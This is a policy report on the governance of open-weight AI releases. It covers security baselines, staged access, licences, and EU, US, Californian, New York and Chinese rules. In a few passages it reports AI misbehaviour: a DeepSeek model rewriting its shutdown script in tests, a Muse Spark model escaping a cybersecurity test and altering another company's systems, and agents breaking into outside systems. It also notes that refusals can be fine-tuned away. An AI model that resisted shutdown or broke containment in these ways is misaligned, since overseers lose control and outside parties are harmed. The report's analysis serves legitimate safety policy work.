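Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products already on the market. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also meet security requirements for their products and keep a list of each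 product's components.

The Act is lighter on free and open-source software. People who publish it without any commercial activity are mostly exempt. An "open-source steward" is an organisation, typically a software foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities, but it doesn't face the Act's fines. It is unclear how much support makes an organisation a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the guidance for not clearly exempting organisations that help only incidentally.

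How far the Act covers model files is also unclear. It defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code", according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. Weights are numbers, so a safetensors file on its own probably falls outside this definition, though a regulator could argue that the numbers work like code once a computer loads them. Any Python code that comes with the weights is software. The Act applies most clearly to models inside products. If a company sells a program that contains a model, the whole program is a product, and the company has to check the security of its components, including free ones. If attackers were exploiting a backdoor in such a model, the seller would probably have to report it. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is much less certain to count as a vulnerability.

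Open-weight developers can't assume that they qualify for the lighter rules. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* (2026) explains that, under the Act, open-source software needs openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Many model licences are more restrictive. A developer that uses free weights to sell related services may also be engaging in commercial activity. The position of hosts is clearer, because storing other people's open-source software in a public repository does not by itself make them manufacturers. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it isn't binding, so courts may have to settle some of these questions.

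### A minimum baseline

Developers should keep unreleased weights in a few monitored places and limit who can copy them. A developer whose model is clearly weaker than several public ones could reasonably stop at SL2, since SL3 costs much more. At release, all developers should use the safetensors format, sign all the files and keep the signing key away from the host. They should post the public key on their own websites, along with a record of the model's origin, a list of its components and an address for reporting flaws. These steps cost very little compared with training a model.

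A host should treat every upload as a possible attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws two familiar lessons from the break-in: isolate anything that executes code, and use short-lived credentials with no more access than necessary. Hosts should also scan public files for exposed passwords and access tokens, which might have found the 14 credentials before the agents did. They should verify accounts that use a well-known company's name and review new uploads before promoting them on a trending list. Hosts also need someone on call at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

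A deployer should confirm the publisher's identity, verify the signature and record the hash of the exact version it tested. It should switch off automatic updates so that a new version can't reach users before anyone has checked it. If the publisher provides no signature, the deployer can at least compare the hash with copies from independent sources, though they may all come from the same bad upload. It should first open the files on an isolated machine and review any bundled code before running it. It should also give the model as few permissions as possible. A hospital tool that drafts letters doesn't need permission to send them or to change patient records, and withholding those permissions limits the harm if a correctly signed model has a backdoor.

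## Widening access in stages and choosing licence terms

A developer that is unsure about publishing a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers for a few people, see what they do with it, and widen access from there. The best-known early example of a staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, and published successively larger versions until it released the full one that November. Each version was a public download, so OpenAI could learn from the smaller ones but couldn't take them back. Newer schemes change how people can access a single model, leaving the irreversible step of publishing its weights until last.

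### From a monitored service to public weights

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it still controls | What new misuse it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service for vetted users | What defenders can do with the model, and which flaws they find | Who has access, the filters, the logs and the off switch | A vetted user, or someone with a stolen login, abuses the model |
| Monitored service for everyone | What kinds of misuse people attempt, and which get past the filters | The same, though it knows less about each customer | Strangers trick the model with clever prompts or spread an attack over many accounts |
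| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how quickly its refusals weaken | The weights, the training jobs and customers' accounts | Customers train away refusals or add dangerous skills |
| Weights for vetted researchers | How the model works inside, and how well its safeguards survive tampering | Its agreement with each recipient, but not the copies | A recipient leaks the files or misuses them unobserved |
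| Public weights | Whatever people choose to report or publish | The licence, its own download page and later versions | Anyone can retrain the model and run it in private, permanently |

In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines treats the early stages partly as a way to help defenders. People with access to a monitored service can look for weaknesses in their own software, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. If they can also fine-tune the model, they can build new tools. For example, the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers that check content against a written policy.

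Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, but the weights stay on the company's machines. Hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary chat service. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to prepare for an open release usually won't want to block harmful training data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But an attacker who expects the weights to be public soon has a good reason to wait, since nobody will be monitoring fine-tuning after the release.

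A trial that finds no serious misuse is therefore only moderately reassuring. Suppose 10,000 people use a monitored service and the company finds none. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of users, or 3 in 10,000. If a million people later run the model themselves, 300 of them would misuse it seriously at that rate. The real number could be higher, because the trial leaves out people who waited for the weights to be released, and the company may have missed some misuse during the trial.

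Giving weights to vetted researchers is the riskiest intermediate stage because the files can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 200 recipients, it is about 87%. For some research, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes as an alternative. These are controlled environments where people can experiment with a model without getting the raw weights. A developer could also let researchers examine the model's internal workings on the developer's own machines, which would give them much of what a download offers.

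### Deciding when to open the next stage

In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety. They want government bodies such as AISI to develop the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, a precise claim that the model is safe enough, with evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. Most models would still qualify for public release. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, through a process similar to applying for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank or from dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies. Under the scheme, some models could be too dangerous for any open tier, and most of the world might never get to use them.

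Thinking Machines would widen access when evidence about both the model and society supports it, which can lead to a different decision from the think tank's scheme. For example, a model might be able to break into computers running a common but outdated program. The think tank's scheme would keep it restricted until its developer could show that it meets the safety standard, whereas Thinking Machines' proposal would let the developer publish it once enough people had replaced the program. That is sensible if they have replaced it, but the developer decides whether they have, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

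Neither proposal contains a usable trigger. Özcan and colleagues say who should set the thresholds but not what they should be, and they acknowledge that the national institutes have quite different priorities. Thinking Machines leaves open how to measure society's readiness, what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, and what changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should halt the process. It promised a fuller framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

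The company has nevertheless put the approach into practice. On 5 November it launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with closed weights, and said it intended to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete (Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). Until then customers could fine-tune the model but not download the result. The new model scored 31 on a general index of ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, and Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). Caution was justified because the earlier Inkling tests provided little evidence about a model so much more capable.

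A week of closed access barely inconveniences users and lets the company change its mind about releasing the weights if the testers find something alarming. But a week is much too short for defenders to find flaws and get repairs installed, or for the company to learn much about patterns of misuse. Announcing the intended release date before the tests are finished also puts unwelcome pressure on the testers, because it makes a delay more embarrassing.

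DeepSeek published a more definite rule on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the company will place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant area than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
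- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of leading closed ones. They need a further analysis against the company's "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, along with strict safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the committee must approve these releases too.

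Approval for DeepSeek's hosted service does not cover release of the weights, and the company will test each model without the service's filters before publishing it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters active and 40% without them. Testing only the hosted service would have shown the lower rate.

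DeepSeek's tiers combine a marginal standard with an absolute one. The boundary of L1 rises with each stronger open release. The red lines could stop this, but they apply most strictly to L2 and L3. The committee has at least seven members from teams including management, legal, product and safety, and it may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Liu doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A developer could address that doubt by letting an outside body confirm the tier before release.

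### Who gets in early

Staged access favours people the developer already knows. A small firm that makes hospital software may need a head start on attackers as badly as a large security company does, but it is less likely to be on the developer's list of trusted partners. Researchers face the same problem, and Thinking Machines supplies some of the best evidence for their complaint. It says that people understand how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a model's reply. A developer would have struggled to predict which researchers to vet for that work.

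Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety work on open-weight models. This makes experiments affordable for people without their own computing hardware. But the company chooses the projects, and a researcher who depends on its credits may hesitate to embarrass it. Credits also can't replace a permanent copy of the model.

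Small developers may also lose out. Özcan and colleagues admit that controlled access requires ongoing spending on monitoring and infrastructure. A university group that can upload a file to Hugging Face may be unable to run a monitored service for six months first, so requiring every developer to complete every stage would shift open publishing towards large companies. Requiring the stages only for models near or above a capability threshold makes more sense, because few small groups can train such models anyway.

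The strength of the objection depends mainly on how long the restrictions last. An outside researcher loses little by waiting a week but a great deal if the weights are never released. Developers could make the process fairer by publishing their criteria for access and letting a university body or public institute choose the participants. They could also guarantee the right to publish unfavourable results, which METR did not have when it reviewed the testing of gpt-oss. Each stage could have an end date, by which the developer must either open the next stage or publicly explain the evidence for delaying it. These measures would not fully replace open weights for research, but they would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through inertia.

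### Publishing a model that cannot run alone

Several techniques would let people run part of a model, or an encrypted or locked version of it, while the developer kept a veto over its use. Casper and colleagues consider these techniques possible intermediate stages, though using them doesn't count as an open-weight release because users can't run the full model independently.

In split deployment, the developer publishes some of a model's layers, the successive steps in its calculation, and keeps the others on a server. A user's computer can't complete the calculation without the server, so the developer can refuse a request or end a user's access. This arrangement is slow because each token the model generates requires another exchange with the server. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer includes 50 seconds of waiting for the connection.

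Security is also uncertain. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers or train substitutes that imitate them. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would need to hide to make it hard. Hiding nearly everything would be safer, but the developer would then more or less be running a closed service.

Hardware locking restricts a model to particular secure chips, which check that they have permission to run it. Most users don't own such chips, and smaller developers may not be able to afford the system that certifies them. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data that stays encrypted, would let a developer publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. Existing software can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the larger gpt-oss model has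 more than a thousand times as many.

### What a licence can enforce

Once the weights are public, the licence is one of the few controls the developer has left. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, alter, republish and sell the model, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices. DeepSeek mostly uses MIT, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists Apache 2.0, which also gives users a licence to relevant patents. A restrictive licence, such as the one Meta wrote for Llama, forbids certain uses.

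The licence affects what a developer can do about a harmful copy of its model. Suppose someone modifies a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uploads it to Hugging Face. The MIT licence allows this, so the developer has no complaint under the licence, although Hugging Face can still remove the file under its own rules. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the developer can report the breach to Hugging Face and ask for a takedown, and it can also sue. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, which might help show where a renamed copy came from.

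A licence may be hard to enforce in court, even when the breach is clear. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on contract law. A contract generally binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed.

Licence terms are hard to enforce in practice. Meta's licence for its open-weight models explicitly prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues recount that people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. The prohibition gave Meta grounds to object, but Meta could not use it to stop the download, see what was happening on a private computer or delete the copies. A lawsuit from an American company is also unlikely to deter a foreign military.

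Use restrictions work best on people with something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read the licence, and a host that wants good relations with developers will probably act on a credible complaint, but a criminal is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. A broad or vague restriction can therefore burden honest users more than dangerous ones, for example by deterring a firm that wants to build a scheduling tool for an army clinic. A developer that wants grounds for takedowns would do better with a short list of specific prohibitions, though even these may disqualify its model from the exemptions that EU law gives to open-source models. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to publish, the developer should assume that the most dangerous users will ignore the licence.

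## What regulators require of open models

Developers who test, stage and sign their releases mostly do so voluntarily. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. But the EU and California already require documents, risk assessments or incident reports from some developers, and New York will begin doing so in January 2027. China mainly regulates companies that offer AI services to its public, though it has proposed export controls that could apply to weights.

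Which duties apply depends largely on how much computing power went into training. Lawmakers count arithmetic operations, and a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the level at which the EU adds its strictest duties, but well under half the level at which California's law begins to apply. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before testing anything and so knows early which rules to plan for.

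### The EU exemption and its conditions

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, which are the applications that companies build on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, images or video. Uploading the weights to a public site where Europeans can download them puts the model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

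The EU normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to *Open Source and AI*, a guide from the French consultancy inno3, developers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

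The summary has to follow an official template. It covers the types of content, their sources and how the developer collected them, including the main websites the developer scraped. That is much less than the data itself, so a model can count as open source under the AI Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. inno3 calls the EU's definition minimalist because it doesn't ensure that anyone could reproduce the model.

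To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The guidelines allow some narrow, proportionate safety terms, so a licence with a short list of specific prohibitions is more likely to qualify than one with a general ban on harmful use.

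Charging for the model also disqualifies it. Posting it free on Hugging Face or GitHub doesn't count as charging, but inno3 warns that selling hosting, fine-tuning or a paid interface for the same model may count, and that the boundary is still vague. This affects most large publishers of open weights, since companies such as Moonshot and Thinking Machines sell access to the models they give away. They wouldn't lose much, though, because a company that can train such a model can afford to document it, and many already publish most of the information in a model card. The uncertainty is worse for a university spin-off that charges a few customers for support.

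The exemption for AI systems is worded more broadly but has less effect. It covers systems released under a free licence unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act or required to tell people that they are dealing with AI. As inno3 points out, the remaining systems would have had no duties anyway. If the hospital's supplier turned its altered Kimi model into a diagnostic device, the full rules for high-risk systems would apply to the company selling the device, not to Moonshot. The Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for products that contain software.

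### Why the most capable models lose the exemption

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. According to inno3, about a dozen companies worldwide, including Meta and DeepSeek, have passed the threshold.

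An open model above the threshold loses all the exemptions. Its developer must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU excuses developers of open models below the threshold from documentation because anyone can inspect what they publish. But inspection doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack, and the developer can no longer fix the model once its weights are published.

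The voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to meet these duties. Signatories examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek chose nearly the same list for its December 2026 policy. Signatories must also make their safeguards withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they will release the model. Refusal training alone probably could not meet that requirement for a model with public weights.

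But the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so it doesn't set the pass mark that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss lacked. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the law.

### When a modifier counts as a developer

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff under the guidelines is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an ordinary model, the new duties cover only the modification, so the modifier documents its own changes and data. A modifier that exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

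Hardly anyone who modifies an open model will cross the threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on a billion tokens of medical letters would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about one five-thousandth of the threshold, and removing the model's refusals takes even less.

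The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, and demanding a full risk assessment from everyone who adapts a model to their own files would make no sense. But it is based on how much effort a modification takes, and very little effort can remove the safeguards. In practice, the EU makes the original developer plan for tampering and relies on criminal law, the rules on AI systems and the host's terms of use to deal with whoever tampers with the model.

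### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

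An order to withdraw a model would be less effective if its weights were open, because European companies that already had the files could keep running them. The Commission's most useful power over open models is therefore probably to request test results before the weights are released.

The Act may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems and would leave the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. Changes to copyright law could affect open developers more. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report recommending that courts presume a developer used a protected work unless it has been fully transparent about its data, and in April the French Senate passed a bill with a similar mechanism. An open developer that has published only a vague data summary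 would be exposed to this presumption. inno3 expects copyright to cause increasing friction.

### The White House framework

No US federal law requires developers to test their models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House finished the framework for these reviews in the first week of August and decided not to publish it. Reuters reported that the framework excludes open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to models made by American companies.

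The reviews assess a model's cybersecurity capabilities before its public release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that they cover only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, and that there is no public definition of state of the art. The White House has not explained why it excludes open models, but Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a review rather ineffective. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models, to compete with cheap and capable Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building American open source.

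The wish for more American open models is a valid consideration, since a slow or unpredictable review could discourage companies from releasing them. The argument about safeguards is much weaker. Hacking ability remains after safeguards are removed, so the government can learn at least as much from testing it in an open model as in a closed one. Testers would have to use a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

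MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, blames the exclusion partly on a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far. The article's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got out of a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the tests that apply to version 1.1.

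Some of the article's other arguments are weaker. In response to the concern that safeguards can be removed from open models, it notes that people can also get around those of closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. That is true, but the operator of a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customer. The article also argues that a ban on models that fail their review would be enforceable, because people mostly get weights from hosts such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Such a ban would probably keep ordinary businesses from using a banned model, but it would do little about an attacker who already had a copy, and nothing about hosts in other countries unless their governments helped. MacCarthy accepts that last point and wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, using access to the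 American market as leverage.

Reviewing a model before publication avoids most of these enforcement problems, because only the developer has the files at that point. A voluntary review depends on the developer's cooperation, but MacCarthy considers this one voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The government had already issued an abrupt export-control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June.

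### The accord of 29 September

The White House obtained another set of promises after several companies admitted that their agents had broken into outside systems. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

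The accord's commitments cover how a company runs itself, so they could improve open releases by Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI even though the August reviews do not cover those releases. For instance, an auditor could ask whether Meta had tested a stripped version of Muse Spark. But neither Amazon, whose Ergo is the leading American open model, nor any Chinese developer has signed the accord. It is also voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking it.

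On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. At or before release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments in each release report, and disclose whether outsiders took part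 in those assessments.

eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Large companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised it for sparing start-ups and smaller companies that are less likely to build powerful models. That reasoning leaves out open release, which makes even a small company's model available to everyone. The 10²⁶ threshold probably exempts most open developers anyway.

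New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and uses the same revenue test for large developers, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

Both laws mainly make companies write down what they will do and then hold them to it. Neither lets the state stop a release because the model is too dangerous. A large developer could publish a framework with weak standards for open weights, meet those standards and release the model lawfully, although journalists and customers could at least read them. An open developer also has trouble with the reporting duty, since it can report only what it hears about. California added to the supply of outside testers in September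 2026 with two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state schemes to certify AI evaluators and register auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two competing federal proposals would override large parts of these state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Like California's law, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights.

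The bill sets three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would also write a risk framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also need continuous assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, with a report at least every six months. A start-up with huge investment and almost no revenue could therefore publish a frontier model and have to provide only the model report and incident reports.

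The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that already offered the model as a service would then have to publish a new report to release the weights. This resembles DeepSeek's rule that approval of its hosted service doesn't cover the weights. But the bill allows the developer to publish the report at the same time as the model, so thousands of people could have the files before anyone had read the report.

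The definition of catastrophic risk also helps with the problem of a moving baseline in marginal-risk standards. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It excludes information that is already available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's open model. However, the part of the definition on weapons covers help only if it "is not publicly available", and a company might argue that a rival's free model makes it available. Congress could fix this by adding "other than a foundation model" to that part too.

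Another clause counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Nobody needs authorisation under a permissive licence, but if a licence forbids removing safeguards, every copy with them removed might count, and the developer would have to report each one within 72 hours of learning of it. California avoids this problem by counting only modifications that hurt someone.

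### Who could block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the maximum fine for breaking an order at $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would be crimes.

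An order could apply to particular channels of access, so Commerce could let a company keep selling a model through a monitored service but forbid it to publish the weights. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

The order would be much less useful after publication. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. This might include a host that kept distributing the files for the developer. The order apparently would not bind a stranger unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the files the week before, although it would nominally cover the stranger's altered copy.

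Anthropic's draft bill would make a release harder to stop. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the companies they assess, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

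Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

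| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, plus annual auditors for large companies and licensed verifiers for the largest | The developer, plus evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who may block a release | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | A federal judge, if Commerce asks and proves its case |
| Open weights | No exemption; opening a hosted model can require a new report, and orders extend to modified copies | No separate treatment in the published accounts by Hashim and Bot Mutiny |

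Whether an official or a judge has the power to stop a model matters far more for open weights than for a hosted model. A court order that takes three weeks still ends the public's exposure to a hosted model, but it can do little about a model whose weights were published on the first day. A mistaken order, by contrast, delays an open developer's release by 45 days. That difference favours a short emergency power, though an administration might still use it against a company it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds, so a developer would have little protection during those 45 days.

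Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes to the draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz doubts that the company understands what was wrong with the draft.

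Both proposals would stop states from enforcing their own frontier-safety rules, including SB 53 and RAISE. Neither is close to passing, so for now a developer should plan around the state laws. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Other bills would instead create new liability for developers.

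### China's rules

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Uploading weights does not in itself count as offering a service to the public, so most of the duties fall on the deployer. But in a 2024 technical document, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, told companies building on someone else's model to choose one that had already been filed. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its open model therefore has a reason to file it.

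The assessments mostly test what the service will say. Under the 2024 document, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. A model's test result applies only to the unmodified version.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, addresses the risks of open release more directly. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models built from it, and that criminals can use open models to make harmful ones. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. DeepSeek's tiers, which are the company's own policy, are more specific about when a company should keep its weights private.

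The most direct controls on weights may come from trade law. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' access to it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

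The exemption makes sense because a licence can't bring back files that people worldwide already hold, but it also means that the first release matters most. If a new Chinese model used a listed technology that nobody had yet published, its developer might need a simplified licence to upload the weights, and after that everyone could share them freely. China would then have a government decision before an open release, which neither the EU nor the United States has. The ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims, but it could also use the licences to keep valuable technology in China, so a refusal wouldn't necessarily mean that a model was dangerous.

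### The rules side by side

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Which open models | What the original developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | In force | General-purpose models under a free licence, generally above 10²³ operations | Copyright policy and training-data summary | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
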